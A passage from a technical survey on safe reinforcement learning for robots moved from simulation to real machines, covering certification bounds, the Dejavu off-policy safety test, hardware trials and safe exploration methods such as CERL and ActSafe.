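where N is the number of Lab rooms and KL measures how far the Lab stage moved the distribution from the one that simulation produced. With δ = 1%, the deduction is at least 7 percentage points for 1,000 rooms, 19 for 100 and 57 for ten. A laboratory with ten real rooms would therefore certify almost nothing. Hsu and colleagues used 1,000 rooms, and their Lab was itself a simulator with realistic layouts.

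The certificate, computed with a slightly tighter formula, was that at least 70.8% of runs would be collision-free. The rate was 79.4% in new simulated rooms, and 26 of 30 runs on the real robot were safe. These results agree with the certificate, but one that allows collisions in 29% of runs is far too weak for a critical limit. The certificate also assumes that the real rooms come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms, which Lab data cannot confirm.

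In one cluttered real room, the system was too cautious. The backup policy kept taking over, and the robot finished none of its three runs. When Hsu and colleagues lowered the distance that triggers the backup from 10 cm to 5 cm, the robot reached the goal. In the Lab simulator, though, the lower setting had reduced the success rate from 79% to 68%.

SafeAPT tests policies on the real machine one at a time. Kaushik and colleagues first built a large collection of policies in simulation, each for a different outcome, and scored every policy by its worst safety result across several simulated dynamics. A statistical model then predicts each policy's safety score on the real robot. It starts from the simulated scores and updates after every real trial. The robot may try a policy only if

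predicted safety − κ × uncertainty ≥ safety limit.

The robot tries the policy with the largest expected improvement in reward among those that meet this condition. With κ = 2, the chance of a violation in any one trial is at most 2.3% if the model's predictions and error bars are accurate.

In one experiment, a robot arm had to hit a hockey puck towards a target without sending it too near the edge of a table, on a surface with unknown friction. It had no violations in eight repeats of 15 shots. There were 4.4 violations per repeat on average when the safety model didn't learn from the real shots, and 3.0 when the simulator had used only one friction value, so both the real data and the varied simulation reduced violations. But a method that learns from real trials has to take some risk in each one, and an early mistake would be serious if the limit were a person instead of a table edge.

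### How much a clean trial proves

If a policy violates its limit in a fraction p of runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Independent runs without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A policy that fails in 26% of runs still has a one-in-20 chance of passing a ten-run trial with no failures. For larger trials, the failure rate that gives a one-in-20 chance of passing is approximately three divided by the number of runs. Factories use the same calculation for sampling inspection. Quality Digest calls it the success run theorem, and ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2023) covers samples with no failures.

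To show a violation rate below 1% with one violation allowed, the engineer needs 473 runs instead of 299, and has to choose the larger number in advance. If the engineer changes the policy after a violation, the count starts again from zero. Choosing the best of several policies also weakens the evidence. If five policies each fail in 26% of runs, the chance that at least one of them has ten clean runs is 23%.

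The formula requires independent runs, but runs on one machine share its wear, its calibration and often the condition of its battery. The policy that starts braking at 1.8 m crashes 22% of carts every time but never crashes a cart with nominal brakes, so it would pass all 299 runs on a nominal cart. Single runs on 12 different carts would have a 95% chance of revealing the problem. SafeAPT's 120 clean shots would put the violation rate below 2.5% if they were independent. However, the shots in each repeat shared a collection of policies and a safety model, so it is more cautious to count the eight clean repeats, which leave up to a 31% chance of at least one violation in a new repeat.

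A simulator can supply 2,995 runs in minutes, but the bound then applies to the simulator.

### Testing a candidate on another policy's data

Testing a policy on the real machine exposes the machine to a policy that may be unsafe. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, which Rohan Tangri and Jan-Peter Calliess published in November 2026, avoids this. Their method, Dejavu, assumes that a safe "baseline" policy already runs the real system. It uses the baseline's data to test a "candidate" policy from simulation before the candidate takes any action on that system.

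Tangri and Calliess object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and doesn't certify a particular policy for a particular machine. The objection is right in practice because, although SPiDR's theorem does cover individual policies, an engineer can't check its conditions without the real system.

Dejavu estimates the candidate's cost by giving more weight to actions that the candidate would take more often. The weight of an action is

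ρ = candidate's probability of the action / baseline's probability of the action.

Suppose that at a certain gap the baseline brakes in 90% of runs and coasts for one more step in 10%, while the candidate would brake in 80% and coast in 20%. Runs where the baseline coasted then get a weight of 20/10 = 2, and runs where it braked get a weight of 80/90 = 0.89. In 1,000 baseline runs, the cart enters a safety margin in nine of the 900 runs with braking and five of the 100 with coasting, a rate of 1.4%. Without letting the candidate control the cart, we can estimate its rate from the same runs as (9 × 0.89 + 5 × 2)/1,000 = 1.8%.

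Over many steps, the program multiplies the weights together and applies the product to each cost. The product can become enormous: a weight of 1.05 on each of 100 steps gives 131. Dejavu therefore caps it at ρ_max, which was 2.72 in the experiments. The statistic for one run is

X = Σ γᵗ × min(ρ₀ρ₁…ρₜ, ρ_max) × cₜ.

If the cap never takes effect, the average of X equals the candidate's true expected cost over the recorded steps. Capping each step's weight at 1 instead would prevent X from ever exceeding the baseline's own cost, so the test would not detect any cost that the candidate adds.

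The baseline has to act partly at random. If it always brakes at 2.4 m and the candidate always coasts there, braking has a weight of zero. Every later cost in the record is then multiplied by zero, so a reckless candidate appears perfectly safe. The average weight reveals this problem because it should be 1 but is 0 here.

### The betting bound and the promotion rule

An average over a limited number of runs could be low by luck, so Dejavu calculates an upper confidence bound. It divides X by its largest possible value to get a number Y between 0 and 1. For each possible true average m, it then simulates a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets before each run that Y will fall below m:

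new capital = old capital × (1 + bet × (m − Y)).

If the true average is m or higher, these bets make no profit on average. Ville's inequality (1939) then implies that the capital has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α. With α = 5%, the program rules out m once the capital reaches 20. The upper bound is the highest value that the program hasn't ruled out.

The small-trial formula is a special case. Let Y be 1 for a run with a violation and 0 for a clean one. With the largest permissible bet, 1/(1 − m), each clean run multiplies the capital by 1/(1 − m). For m = 1%, the capital reaches 20 after 299 clean runs, but a single violation reduces it to zero. Dejavu caps the bet at half that size. At this cap, it would need 595 clean runs, but a violation would only halve the capital, so the test could continue.

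Many confidence bounds are valid only for a sample size that the engineer fixes in advance. The betting bound holds at every sample size at once, so the program can check it after each batch of runs and stop as soon as the candidate passes. It promotes the candidate to control the real system if

upper bound on the average of X + allowance for later costs ≤ d,

where d is the cost budget. The allowance covers costs after the recorded steps, and is only 0.004 for runs of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99. If the candidate hasn't passed when the test's data budget runs out, or if its capital is growing too slowly to get there, the program refuses it and the baseline stays in control.

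The probability that an unsafe candidate passes is at most α, however inaccurate the simulator is. But a poor simulator produces candidates that fail or take longer to pass.

### One failure budget for all updates

An engineer who keeps improving a policy will run many tests. If each has a 5% chance of promoting an unsafe policy, the chances can add up to 100% after 20 tests. Dejavu instead limits the total chance over the system's whole life. In the experiments this limit was 7.5%, with another 2.5% for the possibility that the first baseline was unsafe. Dejavu assigns half of the 7.5% to the first baseline, a sixth to the next, then a twelfth, and so on. These fractions never add up to more than 1, however many updates follow.

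The first test gets half of the first share, or 1.9%, and the rest is reserved for later candidates in case the program rejects the first. If the first candidate passes, its 1.9% carries over to the next baseline's first test, which then has 2.7%. The 1.9% can be reused because promoting a safe candidate isn't an error and so uses none of the allowance. Over a long series of promotions, the level approaches 4.8% instead of shrinking to zero.

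After a candidate is refused, engineers can use the same baseline runs to test the next one. But the guarantee holds only if nobody trains or chooses a candidate using data or test results from the current baseline. If an engineer studies the runs after a refusal and corrects the simulator, the guarantee no longer holds until the next promotion provides new data.

### Three simulated benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that moves to goals among hazards, and a small grid with icy tiles. In each task, the "real" system was a second simulator, and the first simulator was deliberately optimistic. For example, the "real" runner had motors 10% to 30% stronger than in the first simulator, and the "real" navigating robot also had a one-step delay that the first simulator lacked. They compared four methods with 20 training runs each.

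| Method | How it produces and checks policies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | trains on the real system, no test | most reward, but policies often exceeded the cost limit |
| High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI) | trains on some real data, tests on the rest | safe, but hardly improved |
| SPiDR | trains in simulators, no test | safe, with less reward than Dejavu |
| Dejavu | trains in a simulator, tests on the baseline's data | kept to its guarantee, with the most reward of the safe methods |

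The comparison with HCPI doesn't isolate the value of the betting test. HCPI made each candidate policy with one update from 64 real runs, while Dejavu trained each of its candidates for about four million simulated steps. Tangri and Calliess chose SPiDR's λ separately for each task by trying several values on three of the "real" systems, whereas Dejavu needed no such tuning.

Twenty runs are also too few to confirm a guarantee that the failure rate is at most 10%. Even if none of the 20 exceeded the limit, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 14%. Support for the guarantee therefore comes from the proof, and the experiments mainly show that the method can improve a policy with a practical amount of simulated data.

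### What Dejavu requires

The proof assumes that the cap on the weights never takes effect, but in the experiments it did. The average weight would have been 1 without the cap, but was 0.98 on the grid, 0.92 for the navigating robot and 0.80 for the runner. Capping lowers the estimated cost, which can make a policy look safer than it is. If the average were 0.80 at every step, the runner's true cost could exceed the estimate by as much as 20, when its limit was 5. This is a worst case, and the policies did stay within the guarantee, but the proof doesn't strictly cover these runs. Keeping the candidate closer to the baseline would reduce the problem but also make the improvements smaller.

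Tangri and Calliess name the amount of data as the main limitation. They prove that the average number of runs before promotion is at least

2 ln(1/α) × (largest possible X − d) / (d − candidate's cost),

leaving out the tiny allowance for later costs. For the runner's first test, a candidate with half the permitted cost needs about 850 runs of 1,000 steps. A candidate at 80% of the limit needs about 2,100, twice as many as one test could collect. In total, Dejavu used 9.6 million real steps per training run on this task, which would take a robot with 50 control steps per second 53 hours.

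The method also assumes that runs are independent and that the dynamics don't change. A cart whose brakes wear out may become unsafe after its policy passes the test. Someone must also supply the first safe controller. For two of the three tasks, Tangri and Calliess selected it with trial runs under the worst dynamics in the "real" range. An engineer with one real machine may not know those dynamics.

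The guarantee limits only the expected cost, so a policy that counts as safe in these experiments could still break the speed limit on several steps of every run. For a cart with a crash budget of 1%, the first test would need at least 2,160 baseline runs, all without a crash. Even then, a promoted policy could crash once in 100 runs.

### Faults and their signs

Violations in the training simulators are probably due to the penalty or the barrier, while violations that occur only under new dynamics are probably due to the model. The table uses the cart as an example.

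| Fault | Sign | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Too little pessimism | no crashes in training, but crashes under held-out dynamics, such as weaker brakes | widen the range of models, or increase the weight on bad cases or disagreement |
| Too much pessimism | the cart stays parked, or stops far from the wall even with the weakest brakes; simulated cost falls but reward never rises | check that some useful policy can meet the penalised budget, then narrow the range or lower λ |
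| Penalty too low | crashes continue in the training simulator after reward has levelled off, and doubling the penalty reduces them | raise the penalty, or remove rewards that the cart can collect on its way to a crash |
| Barrier jumped between steps | the last penalty before a crash varies widely with the starting position, and shorter steps change the measured penalty or crash rate | shorten the steps, and use a barrier that includes speed |
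| Omitted delay | the cart stops safely from high speed but crashes at low speed, and recorded braking begins later than the command | measure the delay, add it to the simulator and train again |

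## What trials on real machines show about transfer

Zero-shot transfer, where a policy trained in simulation runs on the real machine with no further training, is common in robotics. The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes an early case from 2018, in which a robot pushed objects using a policy trained in simulators with random mass, friction, damping and latency.

Most transfer experiments on real machines measure whether the robot does its task. Far fewer report whether it stayed within a limit that training had penalised. For SPiDR, As and colleagues reported this on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1 quadruped. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) flew a quadrotor between obstacles. Three earlier studies with barrier penalties also included hardware trials: *CBF-RL* on a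 humanoid, Kim and colleagues on two large quadrupeds, and Zhang, Peng and colleagues on two vehicles.

| Machine | Limit | Pessimism in training | Penalty | Runs on the machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race car | avoid obstacles, stay in the arena | charge for disagreement among simulators | cost with a budget | 5 | average cost within budget |
| Unitree Go1 quadruped | joints within 75% of their range | charge for disagreement among simulators | cost with a budget | 10 per policy | average cost within budget, no falls |
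| Quadrotor | stay outside cylinders | none | cost that rises near the surface | 10 flights and a 12-leg circuit | no incursion in the flights, one in the circuit |
| Unitree G1 humanoid | distance to obstacles and stair edges | domain randomization only | breach of the barrier condition | no count | walked around obstacles, climbed stairs |
| HOUND and HOUND2 quadrupeds | preferred ranges for gait and posture | varied terrain only | relaxed logarithmic barrier | 5 at each of two step heights | ten successful climbs |
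| Small wheeled vehicle | distance to another vehicle | enlarged obstacle | logarithmic barrier | no count | avoided and overtook the other vehicle |
| Full-size electric car | road edges | not specified | logarithmic barrier | no count | followed the road |

### Domain randomization with and without a charge for disagreement

The SPiDR trials are the most direct test of a pessimistic model. In these trials, As and colleagues ran SPiDR and ordinary domain randomization on the same machines, with the same cost function and budget. The main difference was SPiDR's penalty for disagreement.

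The race car had to reach a goal without hitting any of three obstacles. Harder collisions had a higher cost, and each step outside the arena had a cost of 1. In five trials on the real car, SPiDR kept the average cost within budget. Domain randomization met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the real car.

SPiDR also earned more reward on the car. Policies from domain randomization often drove too fast and overshot the goal, while SPiDR drove more slowly and avoided this. Pessimism usually reduces performance somewhat, but here training in a simulator that left out tyre forces had encouraged speeds the real car couldn't handle, so caution improved both safety and reward.

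In the Go1 trials, As and colleagues gave every policy the same sequences of commands to walk forwards, sideways and in turns. SPiDR met its budget and finished every trial without a fall. Domain randomization again met the budget only in simulation. Both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved to the real robot, so the extra safety did not noticeably reduce performance.

When As and colleagues repeated the Go1 experiment with PPO instead of SAC as the training algorithm, they got the same pattern. Constrained training can be sensitive to the algorithm, so a difference that appeared with only one of them could have come from how that algorithm handled the budget.

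These results are good evidence that penalizing disagreement can reduce cost on real machines. They are weaker evidence that it prevents damage, because the Go1's budget limited time spent inside a safety margin and the results for both machines are averages. Even five violation-free trials on the car would have been consistent with a true violation rate as high as 45%.

The tests were also not fully independent, because As and colleagues refined λ, the weight on disagreement, using measurements from the same machines. On the car, they tried zero and four values from 45 to 65.

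### Two alternatives that failed on the real machine

The risk-averse method RAMU matched SPiDR on several simulated tasks. On the real Go1, however, RAMU's policies followed the commands in only 12 ± 4.8% of trials, and the robot fell in the rest. If each of five trained policies had ten trials, 12% is six successes in 50.

In this comparison, As and colleagues trained RAMU with its default settings, which use a single nominal simulator, and they think the lack of domain randomization is the main reason it fell. RAMU could be combined with domain randomization, but they did not test the combination. The result therefore suggests that a risk measure is a poor substitute for varied simulators on this robot, but it does not show whether using both would help.

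*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes another experiment from 2018, in which randomizing the simulated dynamics was not enough to make a quadruped's policy transfer. The engineers first had to build a better model of the actuators, and then randomized only the remaining uncertainty.

As and colleagues also tried tightening the race car's simulated budget to 7.5 and to zero. This reduced the cost on the real car, but not enough to meet the real limit.

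Part of this failure came from the training algorithm, which never converged to a policy that satisfied the constraint when the budget was zero. The trial therefore doesn't show how a policy with zero simulated cost would have behaved on the car. An engineer whose algorithm can meet a tighter budget might get better results than As and colleagues did.

### A quadrotor trained in one simulator

Tan and colleagues trained their policy in a single simulator, without a pessimistic model. The simulator models the quadrotor as a rigid body that reaches each commanded rotation rate within one step of 0.03 seconds. The starting state, the goal and the positions of four cylindrical obstacles varied from run to run, but the dynamics did not. The simulator is differentiable, so the training program can calculate directly how a small change in the policy would alter a whole flight.

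The safety margin came from the penalty. At a distance of s metres outside the nearest obstacle, the cost is roughly

c = e^(−4s),

which is about 1 at the surface, 0.67 at 10 cm and 0.35 at 26 cm. Inside an obstacle the cost keeps rising but can't exceed 2. This makes it a barrier penalty that stays finite past the limit.

A plain average over the flight would hide a brief collision, so Tan and colleagues combine the costs with a "log-mean-exp":

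C = (1/κ) × ln[ average of e^(κc) over all steps ].

With κ = 20, a 300-step flight with a cost of 1 on one step and zero on the others has C = 0.71, compared with a plain average of 0.003. The method combines the flights in a training batch in a similar way, and a Lagrange multiplier adjusts the strength of the penalty to bring the combined value down to 0.35.

In 10,240 simulated flights with an obstacle between start and goal, the policy always reached the goal and entered an obstacle in 0.44% of flights. When the multiplier was fixed at 4, nearly every flight had a collision. Fixing it at 32 reduced collisions to 0.3% of flights, but the quadrotor reached its goal in only 19% of flights.

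An existing method with a fixed penalty had no collisions in these tests and kept much further from the obstacles, although it flew less efficiently. In more crowded rooms, it reached the goal in only 58% of flights, compared with 99% for the new policy. Tan and colleagues made these comparisons only in simulation, so their real flights have no baseline.

The researchers transferred the policy in two stages. They first ran it in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator, with PX4, a separate flight-control program that carries out the policy's commands. They then flew a tenth of the same test cases on a real quadrotor.

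| | Training simulator | Gazebo with PX4 | Real quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Cost of speed errors | 0.068 | 0.077 | 0.096 |
| Average safety cost C | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Average deepest incursion into an obstacle | 0.1 mm | 18.8 mm | none |

The deepest incursion in Gazebo was 97.1 mm. Tan and colleagues attribute the increase to noise missing from the first simulator and to differences in how the flight controller responds. The policy followed its speed commands almost as well as before, so an engineer who looked only at task performance would have missed most of the change.

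The real flights had no incursions, but their safety cost makes this less reassuring. The training target was 0.35, but the average was already 0.67 in the training simulator and reached 0.84 on the real machine. A constant cost of 0.84 corresponds to a clearance of about 4 cm, so the policy had used up most of its intended margin.

In a harder test, the real quadrotor flew a continuous circuit of 12 legs through a group of four cylinders. The narrowest gap was 1.01 m, while the obstacles in training were always at least 1.4 m apart. The quadrotor reached all 12 goals, but on one leg it cut into an obstacle by up to 8 cm. Counting each leg as a run, that makes one incursion in 22 runs overall. Even if all the runs were independent, the true rate could be as high as 20%.

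An incursion did not necessarily involve contact, because the policy avoided virtual cylinders that the physical obstacles in the room only approximated. Tan and colleagues also measure clearance from the quadrotor's centre of mass. If its propellers reach 15 cm from the centre, a flight with 4 cm of clearance counts as safe, even though the propellers would have hit a solid obstacle the size of the virtual cylinder.

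An engineer should therefore enlarge the obstacles by the vehicle's radius plus a margin for transfer errors. Tan and colleagues suggest basing this margin on the gap between the two simulators. The worst incursion in Gazebo would have given a margin of about 10 cm, enough to cover the 8 cm incursion on the real circuit. One case can't establish that this always works, but it supports using a more accurate simulator to estimate the margin as well as to look for crashes.

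### Barrier penalties on walking robots

*CBF-RL* trained a policy with domain randomization, a barrier penalty and a safety filter, then ran it on a Unitree G1 humanoid without the filter. The robot located obstacles with a camera and walked around them even when its commands would have led to a collision. It then climbed 14 cm stairs made of wooden pallets without a camera view of them, relying on measurements of its own joints and movement. It also climbed concrete stairs outdoors.

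Among these trials, only a test on 30 cm stairs compared policies with and without a barrier on a real robot. The robot climbed up and down with the barrier policy, but without the barrier it caught its feet on the vertical faces of the steps and stumbled, which is the failure the barrier was meant to prevent.

The evidence is thin because the paper does not report how many attempts or violations there were. The stair-climbing rewards also encouraged the robot to lift its feet according to the height of the next stair, and penalised force on the swinging foot. If the comparison policy lacked these terms, they could account for some of the difference. The experiment that separates the effect of the penalty from that of the filter was only in simulation.

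Kim and colleagues do give a count, but of task successes. Their 45 kg robot HOUND climbed a 58 cm step and HOUND2 climbed a 67 cm step, both in all five attempts. The highest step they list from earlier learned controllers that also worked without cameras was 25 cm, on a smaller robot. Relative to leg length, HOUND2's step was about 1.6 times as high as that one. They compared the barrier rewards with ordinary rewards only in simulation.

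These barriers only guide the robot's style of movement, but the gait measurements are useful because they show where a real robot settled within the range a barrier encouraged.

| Movement | Preferred time on the ground per step | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Gallop at 1.26 m/s | 0.29–0.43 s | 0.40 s |
| Gallop at 4.67 m/s | 0.10–0.19 s | 0.11 s |
| Walking on three legs | 0.22–0.50 s | 0.46 s |

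All three values lie inside their ranges, but the value for the fast gallop is only a hundredth of a second above the lower bound. A reward for speed favours short contact with the ground, so the policy moved towards that bound, as policies often do when a limit conflicts with the reward. If the limit were critical, a measurement this close to it would be a reason to widen the margin. Kim and colleagues adjusted the permitted ranges for each task, so the results don't show that one set of barriers works for every task.

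### Two vehicles

The smaller vehicle that Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested steers by turning its left and right wheels at different speeds. They trained its policy on a simple motion model that leaves out mass and tyre forces, and enlarged the obstacles to allow for errors. The real vehicle had to follow a path at 0.7 m/s and overtake another vehicle moving along it at 0.3 m/s.

The baselines were three versions of model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. Every method avoided the other vehicle in all the reported tests, but only the learned policy always overtook it. The baselines got stuck behind it when the points marking the path were 7 cm apart. With points 56 cm apart, the learned policy's mean squared tracking error while avoiding the vehicle was 0.29, compared with 0.43 for the best baseline.

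Computing time explains part of this gap. The vehicle needed a new command every 100 milliseconds, but the baselines took 94 to 140 milliseconds on average to calculate one. The learned policy took 0.04 milliseconds. A faster computer might have helped the baselines considerably. No method had a collision, so the trial doesn't show which is safer.

Simulated tests of the same approach give a better estimate of the risk. Zhang, Peng and colleagues moved a policy from the simple model to a simulated vehicle with different dynamics and put obstacles directly in its path. The vehicle hit them in 23% of runs. At that rate, five runs in a row would be collision-free 27% of the time, so a short demonstration on a real vehicle could easily miss the problem. When the controller also predicted the effects of its actions several steps ahead, the collisions stopped, but the vehicle reached its target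 in 60% of runs instead of 77%.

The other vehicle was a full-size electric car weighing about 1.7 tonnes, the heaviest machine in these trials. Its policy controlled only the steering, while a conventional controller managed the speed. After training on a model, the policy followed a road with boundaries, and further learning on the car improved its accuracy. The policy was learning as it drove in the obstacle test, so that test was not zero-shot. Neither vehicle's results include the number of runs or a violation rate.

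### Fusion plasmas

Engineers can repair a model car after a crash, but on some machines even one safety violation is expensive. One is the tokamak, a fusion device that uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot plasma in place. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that plasma instabilities can grow within milliseconds, too fast for a person to step in.

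Degrave and colleagues brought reinforcement learning to this problem in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022). They trained a controller in simulation and ran it on the TCV tokamak in Switzerland. Researchers have since studied the control of high-performance plasmas on DIII-D in the United States and of the plasma's vertical position in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026). They have also made resistance to modelling errors a goal in itself, as in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026).

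Work on China's HL-3 tokamak handles limits in two ways. In *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024), the policy sets the voltages of the magnetic coils to control the plasma's current, shape and position. The controller clips changes in each coil's voltage command to at most 20 volts per millisecond. A penalty discourages commands that would make the current in a coil cross zero repeatedly.

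The clip works however wrong the model is, because it limits the command itself. The penalty depends on a model's prediction of the coil current, so an error in that prediction can lead the policy to learn commands that break the limit on the real machine. Engineers should therefore enforce limits on commands directly where possible, and use pessimistic models and barrier penalties for limits on the state.

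The wall is a limit on the cart's state. Clipping the brake command can keep the command within what the brakes can deliver, but it can't guarantee that the cart will stop before it reaches the wall.

### Separating the pessimistic model from the barrier

The trials on real machines only partly show how much pessimism and barriers each contribute. As and colleagues isolate the effect of pessimism, because SPiDR and domain randomization use the same cost function. *CBF-RL* comes close to isolating the effect of a barrier but gives no counts. None of the trials in the table compares all four combinations of a pessimistic or nominal model with or without a barrier.

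The cart example shows why all four are necessary. Suppose the barrier makes the cart stop 10 cm short of the wall in its simulator, and the brakes in the pessimistic simulator slow the cart at 4 m/s². The four policies then behave as follows on two real carts, both moving at 4 m/s.

| Training | Starts braking at | Real brakes of 4.8 m/s² | Real brakes of 4.2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model, no barrier | 1.6 m | hits the wall at 0.8 m/s | hits the wall at 1.6 m/s |
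| Nominal model, barrier | 1.7 m | stops 3 cm short | hits the wall at 1.3 m/s |
| Pessimistic model, no barrier | 2.0 m | stops 33 cm short | stops 10 cm short |
| Pessimistic model, barrier | 2.1 m | stops 43 cm short | stops 20 cm short |

A trial that compared only the top and bottom rows would show that the two precautions together prevent the crash, but not which of them was needed. On the cart with the better brakes, either precaution would have been enough. On the other cart, the barrier alone fails, so the pessimistic model is needed. If the real cart had a delay that the pessimistic model left out, the barrier's extra 10 cm might prevent the crash. Because the precaution that matters depends on the machine, engineers should be careful about applying one trial's result to another.

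Such a comparison also needs more runs than most of these trials had. If one policy has no violations in ten runs, another would need at least five in ten for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level (Fisher's exact test). An 80% chance of detecting a difference between violation rates of 20% and 5% would require about 75 runs of each policy, or 300 for all four combinations.

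That is acceptable for a small robot with a soft limit, such as the limit on the Go1's joint angles, where a violation does no harm. It would be reckless for a machine that breaks when it crosses its limit. The engineer can learn more from each run by recording how close the machine came to the limit, not just whether it crossed. On the cart with brakes of 4.8 m/s², one run of each policy shows that the barrier leaves 3 cm of room and the pessimistic model leaves 33 cm, but counting crashes would not distinguish them.

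## Loosening the pessimism with data from the real system

A policy that passes its tests and runs safely may still be slower than necessary. With an assumed braking deceleration of 4 m/s², the cart starts braking 2.0 m from the wall. If its real brakes deliver 5 m/s², it stops 40 cm short of the wall every time. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu et al., 2025) describes the same problem in robotics. Engineers randomize parameters over wide ranges because they don't know the real values, and the resulting policies are robust but inefficient. Some of the states such a policy avoids are safe, and only data from the real machine can show which ones.

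Lowering SPiDR's λ on the real system is a crude use of real data because it reduces the pessimism by the same factor everywhere. Other methods learn a model of the system, so they can reduce the pessimism only where the data support it.

### Narrowing the brake range

Suppose the cart brakes fully from 4 m/s several times on open floor, and every stop takes between 1.54 and 1.66 m. Brake strength is v²/(2 × distance), so it lies between about 4.8 and 5.2 m/s². The worst-case stopping distance falls from 2.0 m to about 1.67 m, and the cart can start braking 33 cm later. At 8 m/s, it can start braking 1.33 m later.

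This works only if the cart's brake strength is constant. If it varied between 4 and 6 m/s² from one stop to the next, measuring more stops would not narrow the range, and 2.0 m would still be the right distance.

The cart also has to collect the right data. A policy trained with a penalty for disagreement brakes gently, so its data contain little information about full braking, such as whether the wheels slip. The penalty discourages the actions that would resolve the disagreement, even though those actions need not be dangerous. For example, full braking from 5 m away stops the cart well before the wall with any brakes in the original range.

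*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) proved that a learner can safely collect data and use it to enlarge the region it may visit. Its algorithm trained a neural network to control a simulated pendulum, which never fell during training. But the method needed manual resets at every time step and divided the state space into a grid, which is impractical for most machines.

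### Keeping each update within the budget

Dejavu avoids exploration by testing each candidate on data from the policy already in control. If the new policy is to collect its own data, every intermediate version has to be safe. As, Krause and Sukhija (2024), in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, propose a method called CERL that aims for this. It repeats four steps:

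1. The current policy runs on the real system, and the program stores the data.
2. The program fits an ensemble of world models, which are neural networks that predict what the system will do next, in this case from camera images.
3. It estimates the policy's expected cost in every model and keeps the highest estimate, C_worst.
4. It improves the policy in small steps that increase J + η ln(d − C_worst), where J is the expected reward, d is the cost budget and η is the weight of the barrier.

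(The paper prints a minus sign before the logarithm, which would reward the policy for approaching its budget.)

As in IPO, the barrier turns the direction of improvement towards lower cost as the policy nears its budget. A long step could still exceed the budget, so CERL's optimiser also limits the length of each step. It can use the slope of the cost and a bound on how fast that slope can change to calculate the highest cost that a step of a given length could produce.

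Suppose each step may use up at most half of the remaining budget. With a budget of 0.25 and a current cost of 0.15, the next three policies have costs of at most 0.2, 0.225 and 0.2375. The cost never reaches 0.25, but progress slows near the limit.

The argument holds only if the first policy is within budget, the ensemble covers the real dynamics, the cost changes smoothly with the policy, and the slope estimates are correct on average. As and colleagues concede that these assumptions are hard to satisfy and that a guarantee is practically impossible in general. They tested CERL on three simulated navigation tasks, with five training runs each and a budget of 25 units of cost per 1,000-step run. CERL was the only one of three methods to stay within budget throughout training. The other two took about 1.5 million steps to come within budget, which would be more than eight hours on a robot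 with 50 control steps per second. But this budget would count a robot as safe even if it spent 25 steps of every run in a hazard zone.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different method, which bounds violations with high probability throughout training if the initial policy is safe. If it is unsafe, violations decay to the same level. The paper also reports deployment on humanoid and aerial robots.

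### Exploring to enlarge the safe set

CERL keeps the policy within the set of policies it can show to be safe, but does nothing specifically to enlarge that set. A cart that maximises reward within the set may never brake hard, so it may never learn that it could brake later.

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, therefore begin with a phase that ignores the reward and looks only for information. Each run in this phase has four steps:

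1. A model gives a prediction and an error bar for the next state at every state and action. Any dynamics within the error bars count as plausible.
2. The program treats a policy as safe if its expected cost is within budget under the worst plausible dynamics.
3. Among the safe policies, it picks the one that could pass through the most uncertain states and actions, using the plausible dynamics most favourable to this.
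4. The policy runs on the real system. The new data shrink the error bars, so more policies count as safe in the next run.

For the cart, uncertainty is greatest for full braking, so ActSafe favours hard stops at first, and the worst-case limit requires them to start at least 2.0 m from the wall. After a fixed number of runs, ActSafe switches to maximising reward under the same limit.

Yarden As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy ActSafe runs is within budget and the final policy is close to the best one it can reach. They assume Gaussian noise, smooth dynamics and costs, a bound on how irregular the dynamics can be, and at least one policy that is safe from the start.

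The proof covers an idealised algorithm that accepts a new policy only if it is close to one already known to be safe. This test is extremely strict. If a run has 20 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step, and a new policy could shift each next state by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the "distance" between the policies is at least 40, twice the highest possible cost of a run. The guaranteed number of exploration runs also grows with at least the sixth power of the run's length. As and colleagues say the algorithm is hard to implement for continuous states and actions, so their practical version checks each policy's expected cost directly.

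The first simulated tests of ActSafe used a Gaussian process on a pendulum and a pole on a cart. ActSafe incurred no safety cost in ten exploration runs. A version that trusted the model's average prediction and an exploration method that ignored safety both incurred costs. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward.

The tasks with camera images were harder, because a neural network with random weights has no useful error bars. As and colleagues allowed 200,000 steps of data collection before safety counted. A robot with 50 control steps per second would take 67 minutes to collect this data. If the limit were critical, a cautious controller would have to collect it. After this warm-up, ActSafe had far fewer violations than earlier methods. In another set of tasks, where rewards were rare, it violated the constraint once.

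### Falling back on a cautious policy

During ActSafe's first phase, the cart makes test stops instead of doing its job. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, explores while it works. It starts with a "prior" policy that is safe but cautious, from a pessimistic simulator or from recorded data. At each step t on the real system, the program calculates

cost so far + γᵗ × pessimistic future cost,

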